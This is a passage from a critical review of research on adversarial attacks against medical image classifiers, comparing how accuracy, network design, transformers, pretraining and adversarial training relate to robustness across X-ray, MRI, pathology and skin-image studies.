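| InceptionV3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| InceptionV4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

InceptionV4 and MobileNet differ in accuracy by one point on unaltered images, or about six or seven of the 650 test images, and by seven points under attack. A hospital that looked only at accuracy on unaltered images could have picked either. MobileNet also did badly with random noise about as visible as the attack, so its weakness was not limited to deliberate attacks.

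The attacks lowered accuracy by 6.9 points for InceptionV3, the less accurate model, and by 17.7 points for InceptionV4. This seems to support the idea that less accurate models are safer, but the two had nearly the same accuracy under attack. The averages also don't show how many of InceptionV4's extra flips were on images that InceptionV3 had got wrong before the attacks.

Their second task gives a clearer result. Three networks labeled every region of the brain in MRI scans, and the researchers scored them by the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted region matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. On unaltered scans, U-Net scored 0.862 and a DenseNet 0.861, but under attack U-Net fell to 0.453 and the DenseNet to 0.667. The researchers had kept the networks' sizes comparable, and the main difference was in the skip connections, which pass information past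 some of the layers. The third network, SegNet, has none, and it fell from 0.842 to 0.470. However, the dataset had only 27 brain scans, of which the researchers kept about five for testing.

### Smaller networks on three kinds of scan

Paschali and colleagues thought that depth helps a classifier resist attacks. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment and reached the opposite conclusion in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained five networks on chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), skin photographs (melanoma or not) and cross-sectional scans of the retina (three diseases or normal). Four were ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and the fifth, CBR-LargeT, was a plain network with five convolutional layers. They trained each network from random weights ten times, on different random splits of the data. They then attacked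 about 150 test images per class with FGSM and 20-step PGD, with full access to the network.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent, in the order unaltered / FGSM / PGD.

| Network | Chest X-rays (ε = 1) | Skin photographs (ε = 0.1) | Retinal scans (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.43 / 88.83 / 88.37 | 96.40 / 92.80 / 92.63 | 96.30 / 88.58 / 78.35 |
| ResNet-8 | 97.43 / 24.63 / 15.07 | 95.53 / 66.30 / 53.30 | 95.53 / 63.85 / 55.85 |
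| ResNet-20 | 97.46 / 15.13 / 7.10 | 95.03 / 49.37 / 38.17 | 95.03 / 63.00 / 35.23 |
| ResNet-32 | 97.41 / 5.77 / 0.43 | 95.07 / 53.23 / 41.83 | 95.07 / 67.88 / 37.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.90 / 9.37 / 0.83 | 95.20 / 49.10 / 43.63 | 95.20 / 68.65 / 36.13 |

On chest X-rays, CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50 differ in accuracy by half a percentage point without an attack, but under a PGD attack CBR-LargeT is 88.37% accurate and ResNet-50 is 0.83% accurate. The researchers advise hospitals that can't defend their models to choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

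There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. Rodriguez and colleagues do not give the scale of ε. They rescaled the images to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 2 on that scale would allow any change. They express the limits used in adversarial training in 255ths, and the test limits are probably in the same unit. If so, the attack on skin photographs changed each pixel by at most a tenth of one brightness step. An ordinary image file stores whole steps, so saving the altered photograph would erase the attack, and an attacker would have to alter the image inside the software after it had loaded. For each dataset, the researchers also chose the ε that produced the widest gap between the best and worst network, so the table shows the most extreme case. Finally, each of the four ResNets is listed with the same clean accuracy on skin photographs as on retinal scans, to two decimal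 places, which is almost certainly a copying error.

None of this threatens the main finding, since even considerable carelessness would not erase a gap of 87 points. But that finding is about the type of network and has little to do with accuracy. CBR-LargeT resisted attack best on all three datasets, though its clean accuracy was the lowest of the five networks on chest X-rays and the highest on the other two datasets (if the copied column is right). Two of the three datasets could therefore support the claim that more accurate networks are harder to flip.

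Size is also a doubtful explanation. Among the ResNets, the eight-layer version resisted PGD best every time, but ResNet-50 resisted it better than ResNet-20 on all but the chest X-rays. CBR-LargeT has few layers, but its 7 × 7 filters double in number from 32 at each layer, which works out at about 8.5 million weights. A shallow ResNet can have far fewer. CBR-LargeT also lacks skip connections, which Paschali and colleagues thought helped brain segmentation networks resist attacks. It therefore differs from the ResNets in at least three ways, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

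Rodriguez and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of non-robust features. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer, and found that CBR-LargeT concentrated on the relevant anatomy while ResNet-50 also used areas irrelevant to the disease. They also drew maps of the decision boundary in which ResNet-50's cases lay closer to the boundary. These boundary maps are weak evidence because they show the boundary of a separate nearest-neighbour classifier rather than the network's own. The researchers fitted that classifier after reducing each network's internal features to two dimensions, which they acknowledge loses information.

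### Is the most accurate hardened network also the most resistant?

The same group then adversarially trained the four ResNets, but not CBR-LargeT. They concluded that, among networks trained this way, the one with the highest clean accuracy will probably also be the most robust. Their results support this less strongly than their wording suggests. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images, then under PGD.

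| Network | Chest X-rays (ε = 10) | Skin photographs (ε = 1) | Retinal scans (ε = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.01 / 82.14 | 88.14 / 82.37 | 78.12 / 47.28 |
| ResNet-20 | 88.27 / 74.05 | 89.56 / 74.49 | 71.01 / 62.56 |
| ResNet-32 | 84.92 / 72.96 | 88.02 / 80.01 | 62.77 / 57.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90 / 61.11 | 89.64 / 74.92 | 88.67 / 67.95 |

On chest X-rays and retinal scans, the most accurate network was also the most resistant to attack, but the second most accurate was the least resistant. On skin photographs, ResNet-50 was the most accurate and came third under attack, although all four networks were within two points of each other on unaltered images. The rank correlation between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack is 0.4 for chest X-rays, 0.4 for retinal scans and −0.6 for skin photographs, an average close to zero.

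Accuracy is also a poor guide to robustness among hardened networks for ordinary photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of such networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 4/255. Three networks with clean accuracies of 75.3%, 75.3% and 75.0% had accuracies of 38.8%, 47.0% and 53.6% under AutoAttack.

### Convolutional networks and transformers on tumour slides

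All the medical networks discussed so far are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters that respond to local patterns. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate, however far apart they are. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a ResNet with a ViT on microscope slides of tumours.

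The main task was to tell three types of kidney cancer apart. The researchers trained the models on 897 patients from a public archive and tested them on 249 from a hospital in Aachen. The second task was to distinguish two types of stomach cancer, with 191 patients for training and 249 from Bern for testing. The models classified 100 small tiles from each slide, and the researchers averaged the results for each patient. The table gives AUROCs under PGD, averaged over five training runs.

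| ε | ResNet, kidney | ViT, kidney | ResNet, stomach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

The two kidney models perform almost equally well on clean images, but the strongest attack pushes the ResNet below chance while the ViT still ranks most patients correctly. The difference under attack was significant at the two higher strengths (p = 0.04 and 0.01) and narrowly missed significance at the lowest (p = 0.06), with no correction for multiple tests. On stomach cancer, the ViT had a clean score of 0.768, slightly below the ResNet's, and was again significantly more resistant at every attack strength.

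The ResNet was much less accurate on stomach cancer than on kidney cancer, and much easier to fool. At the lowest attack strength, its AUROC fell by half on the stomach slides but barely changed on the kidney slides. This may be because the model's scores for the two stomach cancer types overlapped a good deal even before the attack (AUROC 0.782), so a small change in scores was enough to reverse the ranking of many pairs of patients. But the tasks also differ in the number of classes and the amount of training data.

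If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the strongest attack (ε = 0.0015) changes each pixel by well under half a brightness step, so saving the tile as an ordinary image would erase it, as with the skin photographs. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues estimated that a human begins to notice the noise at an ε of 0.13 for the ViT and 0.19 for the ResNet, but they based this on one doctor looking at three tiles.

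### The BiT comparison

A ViT also has more parameters than a ResNet and a larger pretraining set. To test whether either difference explained its resistance, the researchers added BiT, a network similar to ResNet with more parameters and more pretraining, and ran six attacks on 450 tiles from the kidney task. They report that BiT was "even more susceptible" than the ResNet, but in the discussion they describe the two as "equally susceptible". The success rates at the highest of the three small attack strengths don't quite match either statement.

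| Attack | ResNet | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.00% | 46.00% | 12.89% |
| PGD | 50.22% | 45.56% | 14.44% |
| Square (no gradients) | 24.00% | 15.78% | 3.11% |
| FAB (smallest change) | 44.44% | 56.44% | 12.00% |
| AutoAttack | 48.67% | 56.89% | 13.33% |
| AdvDrop (removes fine detail) | 55.78% | 70.00% | 45.11% |

Across all six attacks and three strengths, BiT flipped more often than the ResNet in 11 of 18 comparisons, less often in six and equally often in one. BiT did better at every strength against Square Attack and at the two higher strengths against PGD, but worse at every strength against FAB and AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone could therefore have suggested that BiT was slightly safer than the ResNet. The ViT had the lowest rate in all 18 comparisons, which makes it unlikely that extra parameters or pretraining alone account for its advantage. Under AutoAttack, that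 advantage was a factor of about four to seven, rather than the "orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract.

In the same table, AutoAttack flipped fewer of the ResNet's tiles than PGD did, although it includes versions of PGD and should flip at least as many. This affects how to read all the table's numbers. A further test at ε = 0.1 probably explains the discrepancy. In that test, Square Attack and AutoAttack had the same flip rate as each other on each model, at 54.89% for the ResNet, 58.00% for BiT and 55.78% for the ViT. These rates look like ceilings. Most likely, the two attacks were run only on tiles that the model had classified correctly and flipped all of them at that strength, while the PGD rate also counts changed answers on tiles that the model had already misclassified.

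If so, the models classified only 55% to 58% of single tiles correctly, and averaging over many tiles produced the high AUROC for patients. AutoAttack at ε = 0.0015 would then have flipped about 89% of the correctly classified tiles for the ResNet, 98% for BiT and 24% for the ViT.

Adversarial training closed most of the gap between the ResNet and the ViT under attack. On kidney slides, the adversarially trained ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.954 without an attack to 0.932 under the strongest of the three PGD attacks. The ViT's fell from 0.938 to 0.906, so the ResNet was now ahead. On stomach slides, the same attack lowered the ViT's AUROC from 0.737 to 0.657 and the ResNet's from 0.754 to 0.595. The ViT's large advantage was therefore specific to standard training.

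### Do small gradients make transformers look safer than they are?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues investigated why the ViT resisted attack and found that its gradients were consistently smaller than the ResNet's. Small gradients can mean that a model's score really changes little when the pixels change, which makes the model hard to flip. But they can also stall an attack such as PGD on a model that is easy to flip by other means, a problem called gradient masking.

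The size of the gradient doesn't settle the question on its own. Let m be a model's margin on an image, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of the best wrong one. If the attacker can move every pixel by up to ε, the margin shrinks by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients of m, at least for small changes. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore approximately

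$$d(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x m(x) \rVert_1}$$

How easily a model flips depends on the ratio of its margin to its gradients, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues report only the gradients. For example, a model with a margin of 4 and absolute gradients that sum to 2,000 flips at a change of about 0.002 per pixel. A model with a margin of 1 and a sum of 500 flips at the same change, although its gradients are a quarter as large.

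Their attack results give better evidence that the resistance is real. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, flipped 3.11% of the ViT's tiles and 24.00% of the ResNet's. If the ViT seemed resistant only because its gradients were uninformative, Square Attack should have flipped more of its tiles than PGD did, but it flipped far fewer. The evidence is weaker for stomach cancer, because the researchers ran the full set of attacks only on the kidney task and used PGD alone on the stomach task. Square Attack is also fairly weak at such small strengths, so an attack designed for transformers might flip more tiles.

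The advantage also depends on the changes being tiny. At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack flipped 55.78% of the ViT's tiles and 54.89% of the ResNet's, probably all the tiles each model had classified correctly. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) found the same at a smaller limit in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*. They trained three small networks to diagnose malaria on 27,558 images of blood cells, half of them infected. The networks were MobileNetV3, a CNN with 96.26% clean accuracy; Swin-Tiny, a transformer that relates patches within local windows, with 98.01%; and a small standard ViT. With full access to the models, 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03 reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV3, the ViT and a compressed version of Swin-Tiny to 0.00%. The attack had reversed every correct answer, whereas random guessing between the two classes would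 have scored 50%.

The results were very different under FGSM, the single-step attack. The compressed Swin-Tiny, which stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers to fit on a phone, kept 68% of its answers, while the uncompressed version kept 15%. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, because rounding to whole numbers gives a function that is flat almost everywhere. That explanation is doubtful, because they list the uncompressed model as the source of the gradients for both versions. A single large step based on the uncompressed model's gradients may have missed the compressed model because the two differ slightly. Either way, testing with FGSM alone would have made the compressed model look secure.

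Swin-Tiny resisted attacks made on another network. Hasan and colleagues used MobileNetV3 as a substitute to build altered images, and at ε = 0.1 Swin-Tiny still classified 82% of them correctly, or 81% after compression. The difference between the two designs is a real obstacle for a dishonest clinic without access to the model, but it doesn't protect against someone who has a copy of the transformer, and many transformers start from weights that anyone can download.

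### Large pretrained models for pathology

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended that pathology software move to transformers, and the field has largely done so. Most current pathology foundation models are ViTs that developers pretrain on huge collections of slides and then adapt to many tasks by adding a small classifier. They are more accurate than earlier models on many tasks, so one might hope they are also harder to flip.

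In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven of these models by adding the same pattern of faint noise to every image. They designed the pattern to make a model's internal description of a slide as different as possible from the original description. They made it in about 13 minutes, using 900 images and a model called UNI2-h, then applied it to unseen images of nine kinds of bowel tissue.

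| Model | Clean accuracy | With the fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (used to make the pattern) | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Random guessing among nine classes would give 11% accuracy. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on any model, so the damage comes from the pattern's structure. Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath differ in accuracy by less than a point without the attack and by 23 points with it. The least accurate of the three held up best, but this reflects each model's resemblance to UNI2-h more than its general fragility. Every pattern made on one of the seven models lowered the accuracy of the other six.

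The limit on the noise was 20, apparently out of 255 brightness steps, which would be around 50 times the strongest of the small attacks on the kidney slides. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that transformers resist tiny changes, but they suggest that a transformer gives no protection against larger changes that a pathologist might still overlook.

Wang and colleagues also used the UNI2-h pattern on two pathology CNNs that, unusually, differed widely in clean accuracy. On lung and colon images, KimiaNet's accuracy fell from 92.75% to 46.89% and CSCO's from 83.14% to 20.01%. On tumour images, KimiaNet's fell from 87.21% to 57.51% and CSCO's from 51.03% to 11.59%. The more accurate network kept a much larger share of its correct answers both times. This is the opposite of what the curve for everyday photographs would predict, though it compares only two networks.

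By contrast, one defence made a model slightly more accurate but far easier to flip. The researchers added robustness tokens, small trained inputs intended to stabilise a transformer, to each foundation model. On Prov-GigaPath, the tokens raised clean accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2% but lowered accuracy under the fixed pattern from 48.7% to 9.96%.

The effect was smaller on whole slides. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, an assistant for answering questions about entire slides, through the model it uses to read image patches. SlideChat's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1% across all tasks, and from 79.3% to 60.6% on the clinically important question of whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors.

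Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, found that almost imperceptible fixed patterns also caused errors in ordinary classifiers of skin lesions and retinal scans, and that the classifiers assigned most of the altered images to a few classes. Rodriguez and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a network's design makes little difference to how well it resists attack, but object that it covered only large networks.

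Pretraining may also make an attack easier to prepare. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that an attacker can use everyday photographs, without any medical images, to make patterns that flip a model's predictions if the developers started from a network pretrained on photographs. Hospitals often start this way because they have too few scans of their own. Pretraining can therefore improve a model's accuracy and also help an attacker, without the accuracy itself causing the flips.

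### What the comparisons cannot separate

Clean accuracy barely varies in most of these experiments, partly because Rodriguez and colleagues set out to compare networks that performed equally well. This design is well suited to showing that equally accurate models can differ in resistance, but poorly suited to testing whether accuracy matters. The widest gap between their networks on unaltered chest X-rays was about one point, from 96.43% to 97.46%, while a single network's results typically varied by one to two points between random splits of the data. Even with ten runs per network, the difference is too small to be sure which network is more accurate.

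Each comparison also includes few models. If accuracy and resistance were unrelated, three networks would still rank in exactly opposite order on the two measures one time in six, and two networks one time in two. Pretraining also varies between studies. Paschali and colleagues started from weights pretrained on photographs, Rodriguez and colleagues started from random weights, and the pathology models were pretrained on very large collections of slides.

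The choice of attack can reverse a ranking of models even when nothing else changes. Among the hardened ImageNet networks measured in 2026, a wide ResNet led a small transformer by 48.4% to 46.0% under 100 steps of PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. A gap of less than a point on 1,000 photographs is weak evidence, but the ResNet's 2.4-point lead would have looked convincing to anyone who had run only PGD. The medical studies used FGSM, PGD, transferred images and fixed patterns, with limits that ranged from a fraction of a brightness step to about 20 steps, so their attack figures can't be pooled.

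A more informative experiment would train many copies of one design on, say, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100% of the same scans, so that clean accuracy varied by 20 points or more. The researchers would attack all the copies at several values of ε, with and without gradients, and compare them on the scans that every copy classified correctly, as Su and colleagues did with their 327 photographs. Because the amount of training data might affect resistance directly, they would also need to lower accuracy another way, such as by stopping training early, and check whether both methods gave the same relationship between accuracy and resistance.

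## How much accuracy does it cost to make a medical image model resistant?

In published experiments, making a medical image model resistant to adversarial attacks has led to accuracy losses on unaltered images ranging from none measurable to about 12 percentage points. Most of these experiments use adversarial training. The best-documented large losses come from experiments with a strong attack and a fairly large limit on the change to each pixel. Several of the reports of no loss come from experiments with smaller limits or weaker attacks.

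### How adversarial training works

Standard training searches for the weights θ that make a model's average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training searches for the weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a scan, y is its correct label and δ is the change, which can move no pixel by more than ε. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training. For each batch of scans, developers run several steps of PGD against the current model, then adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the altered scans. Because the weights have changed, they run a new attack for the next batch. Mouton and colleagues estimate that training with ten attack steps per batch takes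 about ten times as much computation as standard training.

Many developers train on a mixture of original and altered scans rather than on altered scans alone. TRADES instead uses a weight, β, to balance accuracy on the original scan against resistance. In the version Mouton and colleagues used, the loss is the cross-entropy on the original scan plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities move when the attack alters the scan.

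Suppose model A gives a collapsed lung a probability of 90% on the original X-ray and 40% on the altered copy, so an attacker can flip its prediction. Model B gives 80% and 70%. With β = 0, only the original X-ray counts, and model A has the lower loss (0.11 against 0.22). With β = 5, model A's loss is 2.86 and model B's is 0.35, so training favours model B. But model B gives the right answer a lower probability on ordinary X-rays, which can lead it to miss diagnoses on borderline scans.

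### Five tasks with small images

Mouton and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. The tasks were classifying tissue under the microscope (PathMNIST), pneumonia on chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), disease on retinal scans (OctMNIST), organs on CT slices (OrganSMNIST) and lesions on breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each task they trained the same convolutional network from random weights in three ways: with standard training, with TRADES (β = 5, ε = 4/255), and so that it could learn only from non-robust features.

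For that last network, the researchers repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with wrong-looking labels, using the training images that the standard network classified correctly. They ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255 to push each image into a randomly chosen class, then changed its label to that class.

Tested on ordinary images with their true labels, this network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on PathMNIST (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (guessing gives 50%). The hardened network scored 83.68% on PneumoniaMNIST, so patterns that no radiologist would recognise were nearly as useful there as the more robust ones.

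If brittle patterns carry that much information, a model that ignores them should do worse on ordinary images. The standard network was the most accurate on all five tasks, and hardening lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST, where the hardened network made about twice as many errors, and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST.

In return, the hardened networks withstood most attacks. Under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, the standard networks misclassified every test image on four tasks and all but one image on BreastMNIST. The table shows the hardened networks' balanced accuracy and how much of it remained under attack.

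| Task | Under AutoAttack | Unaltered images | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganSMNIST | 67.88% | 73.71% | 92% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 73.85% | 83.68% | 88% |
| BreastMNIST | 64.79% | 74.75% | 87% |
| OctMNIST | 59.00% | 72.60% | 81% |
| PathMNIST | 57.45% | 76.08% | 76% |

Most hospitals will see blurred or noisy scans more often than deliberate attacks, so the researchers also tested the networks on MedMNIST-C, which adds faults such as blur, noise, changed contrast and file compression to the same test images. The hardened networks did better than the standard ones on every task except PneumoniaMNIST. Hardening raised balanced accuracy on the damaged images from 24.89% to 45.78% on PathMNIST and from 27.72% to 60.90% on OctMNIST. OctMNIST has four classes, so the standard network's 27.72% is barely better than guessing.

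Whether hardening the network is worthwhile depends on how many images are damaged. On PathMNIST, the hardened network gains 20.89 points of accuracy on damaged images and loses 12.47 on clean ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 37% of images are as badly damaged as those in the test. On OctMNIST the threshold is about 24%. If deliberate attack is the only threat, the hardened network is more accurate once attackers have altered about 18% of the PathMNIST images or 15% of the OctMNIST images. Few hospitals would expect attacks on that scale, but these thresholds treat all errors as equal, and an attacker may choose the cases where a wrong answer benefits them most.

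Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only classification, using 32 × 32 pixel images, a single network design and artificial damage. They also didn't train the standard networks on blurred or noisy images, an easy precaution that might shrink the hardened networks' lead on damaged scans. Hardening lowered accuracy on unaltered images at more than one ε, with a slightly larger drop at 8/255.

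### Separate settings for clean and altered scans

Han, Nebelung and colleagues at Aachen reported a much better trade-off between accuracy and resistance in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021). They adversarially trained a 50-layer ResNet on chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and patches of lung CT, limiting the change to each pixel to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 brightness steps. Plain adversarial training significantly lowered the AUROC on the two small datasets, which had 3,081 MRI slices and 6,691 CT patches. The gap was smaller on 191,027 X-rays, and it disappeared when the researchers used dual batch normalisation.

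Batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks, rescales each internal feature to a common average and spread, then applies a learned stretch and shift. Han and colleagues argue that one set of these settings can't suit both clean and altered scans, and that sharing one smooths away details the model needs. They therefore gave the network one set for clean scans and another for altered scans, and trained all the other weights on both kinds of scan. They found no significant difference in AUROC, sensitivity or specificity from standard training.

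The finding of "no significant difference" is weak because the main X-ray test set had only 202 scans and the researchers counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. A loss of several points could easily have gone undetected. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the model with dual normalisation performed comparably to the standard one overall but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

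A larger problem is that a hospital has to choose which set of settings to use for each new scan without knowing whether someone has altered it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested both choices on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at ε = 8/255. With the clean settings, their network classified 94.91% of unaltered photographs correctly but only 0.10% under AutoAttack. With the other settings, those figures were 82.77% and 46.19%. The network therefore behaves like two models that share most of their weights, one accurate and one resistant.

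Han and colleagues used a much smaller ε, and medical scans may behave differently from photographs, so their clean settings could have kept some resistance. But their results don't show that one setting gives both full accuracy and resistance. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried dual normalisation on kidney tumour slides, and it protected the model no better than plain adversarial training.

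In the Aachen study, hardening also improved the models' saliency maps. Six radiologists rated, from 0 to 5, how well the maps for 100 images from each dataset pointed to the disease. Maps from the standard models averaged about 0.5 on all three types of scan, while those from the hardened models with dual normalisation averaged 2.69 on X-rays, 2.17 on MRI and 2.50 on CT. Adding random noise to the training images didn't give the same improvement, so the adversarial changes seem to matter. Han and colleagues say it is not yet known whether better maps lead to better diagnoses.

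### Other reports of a small cost

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, found that adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy on 6,432 chest X-rays but did reduce it on 3,119 ultrasound frames. Their method trains on adversarially altered images and penalises a model for giving different predictions for the original, the altered copy and a copy with changed contrast. It kept its clean accuracy on X-rays and mammograms and lost a little on ultrasound. Under strong attack on X-rays, plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points more accurate than their method.

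The mammogram result shows why a small loss of accuracy can mean little. The researchers trained with ε = 0.15 and don't say how they measure it, though they call Euclidean distance over the whole image the common choice. If they used that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, then spreading 0.15 evenly over a 1024 × 1024 mammogram changes each pixel by about 0.04 of a brightness step. Training against such tiny changes should barely reduce accuracy. It also added little resistance, as plain adversarial training beat standard training by no more than 5 points at most of the attack strengths.

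Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested their models only with PGD, which can make a model look more resistant than it is. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on dual normalisation, a network trained with ordinary normalisation on a mixture of clean and altered photographs had 88.06% accuracy on clean images and 49.75% under ten steps of PGD, but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. A medical model trained on such a mixture and tested only with PGD could have the same undetected weakness.

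Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, report that adversarial training did not harm a network that judges CT image quality. The network looks for faint cylinders in scans of a plastic block, gives a confidence score that one is present and marks its position. An attack that searches for the smallest change that works fooled the original network about half the time on both tasks. After adversarial training, the attack succeeded 7% of the time on the confidence score, and 13% when the researchers also trained the network to resist attacks on the position.

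That attack was probably not working at full strength. It has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it should succeed almost every time against an undefended network, as the researchers say of such attacks in general. The simpler one-step attack reached 75% on the confidence score. The network gives a single continuous score, and the researchers had to convert it into four classes before they could attack it, which may have given the search poor directions. The 7% is therefore better read as a lower limit on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

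### Pretrained and newer networks

Developers now often start from a large pretrained model, which might reduce the accuracy lost in making a model resistant. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) compares five ways of adapting two pretrained models that outline organs and lesions. Each is scored by the area where the predicted region and the expert's overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, so 1 is perfect. Retraining all the weights gave the highest scores on clean images (0.89 to 0.91) and the smallest average loss on degraded ones, 0.025. LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights, lost 0.048. The most accurate method was therefore also the most resistant, but the tests used 19 kinds of noise, blur and scanner fault, and none was a deliberate attack.

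Attacks are much harder to withstand. BioMedCLIP, a pretrained model that matches medical images with written descriptions, falls to almost 0% accuracy under attack at ε = 1/255, according to *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The paper proposes a defence that adjusts each image before the model classifies it, without changing the model's weights. With this defence, accuracy rose to 34.00% under attack and was 44.63% on unaltered images. The defence seems to reduce accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, but the defended model still misclassifies more than half of them. Defences applied at the time of use also have a poor record against attackers who know about them and adapt.

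It seems possible to make ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, more resistant to attack with little loss of accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025), a benchmark of five newer and older designs on photographs of skin lesions, reports that ConvNeXt's clean accuracy fell from 87.73% to 82.27% after adversarial training, while its accuracy under attack rose from 12.73% to 73.79%.

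The benchmark doesn't reliably show that ConvNeXt is far easier to harden than the other designs, because the others seem to have trained badly. After hardening, the ResNet-50 classified 60.15% of clean photographs correctly but 82.73% of those altered by FGSM, although an attack should never make a model more accurate. The network may have learned to recognize traces that the attack leaves in the images. Two of the hardened models have a clean AUROC below 0.5, so they rank benign moles above malignant ones more often than not. The researchers also trained each model only once and used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. ConvNeXt's own figures fall steadily from clean images to FGSM, PGD and the combined attack, and a loss of about five points is plausible.

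### A hospital the model has not seen

A developer usually measures resistance on scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether a model stays resistant on images from a different hospital. They used CAMELYON17, a set of microscope images labelled for whether the tissue contains a tumour. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs, trained it on images from four hospitals and tested it on a fifth, with ε = 2/255. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then under AutoAttack.

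| Training | Four training hospitals | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.48% / 0.44% | 93.56% / 0.10% |
| Half clean, half altered images | 95.31% / 83.33% | 91.41% / 61.04% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 93.59% / 85.86% | 90.49% / 67.58% |

Hardening lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 4 points. At the unseen hospital, the loss was little more than the typical variation between training runs, about 2 points. Hardening also raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to more than 60%. The network trained on half clean and half altered images also resisted AutoAttack, so mixed training does not always lead to the collapse seen on CIFAR-10.

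However, the same network lost much of its resistance in the new hospital. Attacks flipped about one in eight of its correct answers in the training hospitals and one in three in the new one. A buyer who relies on the developer's figures for resistance would expect far more protection than the model provides. Alhamoud and colleagues found a similar gap with randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an image and can guarantee that no change below a certain size will flip the result. The guaranteed accuracy fell about four times as much in the unseen hospital as in a similar test on pictures of everyday objects.

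The results from the unseen hospital also weaken one of the best arguments for hardening. On Mouton and colleagues' artificially damaged images, the hardened networks were often far more accurate than the standard ones. But on real, unattacked scans from a new hospital, the standard network was slightly more accurate. Similarly, on Han and colleagues' outside test set, the hardened models at best matched the standard one. Adversarial training may help with blur and noise because they resemble small pixel changes. A new hospital brings different stains, scanners and patients, and resistance to small pixel changes doesn't obviously help with those.

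### What decides the size of the cost

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on ε, the limit on the change, so a report that hardening doesn't reduce accuracy means little without it. At about 0.4 of a brightness step, adversarial training lowered the AUROC of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' ResNet on kidney slides by only 0.006. At 2 steps the tissue model lost 2 to 4 points, and at 4 steps the MedMNIST networks lost up to 12. These studies differ in other ways, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within a single experiment in their work on dual normalisation. When they doubled ε from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy with the resistant settings fell from 82.77% to 61.84%.

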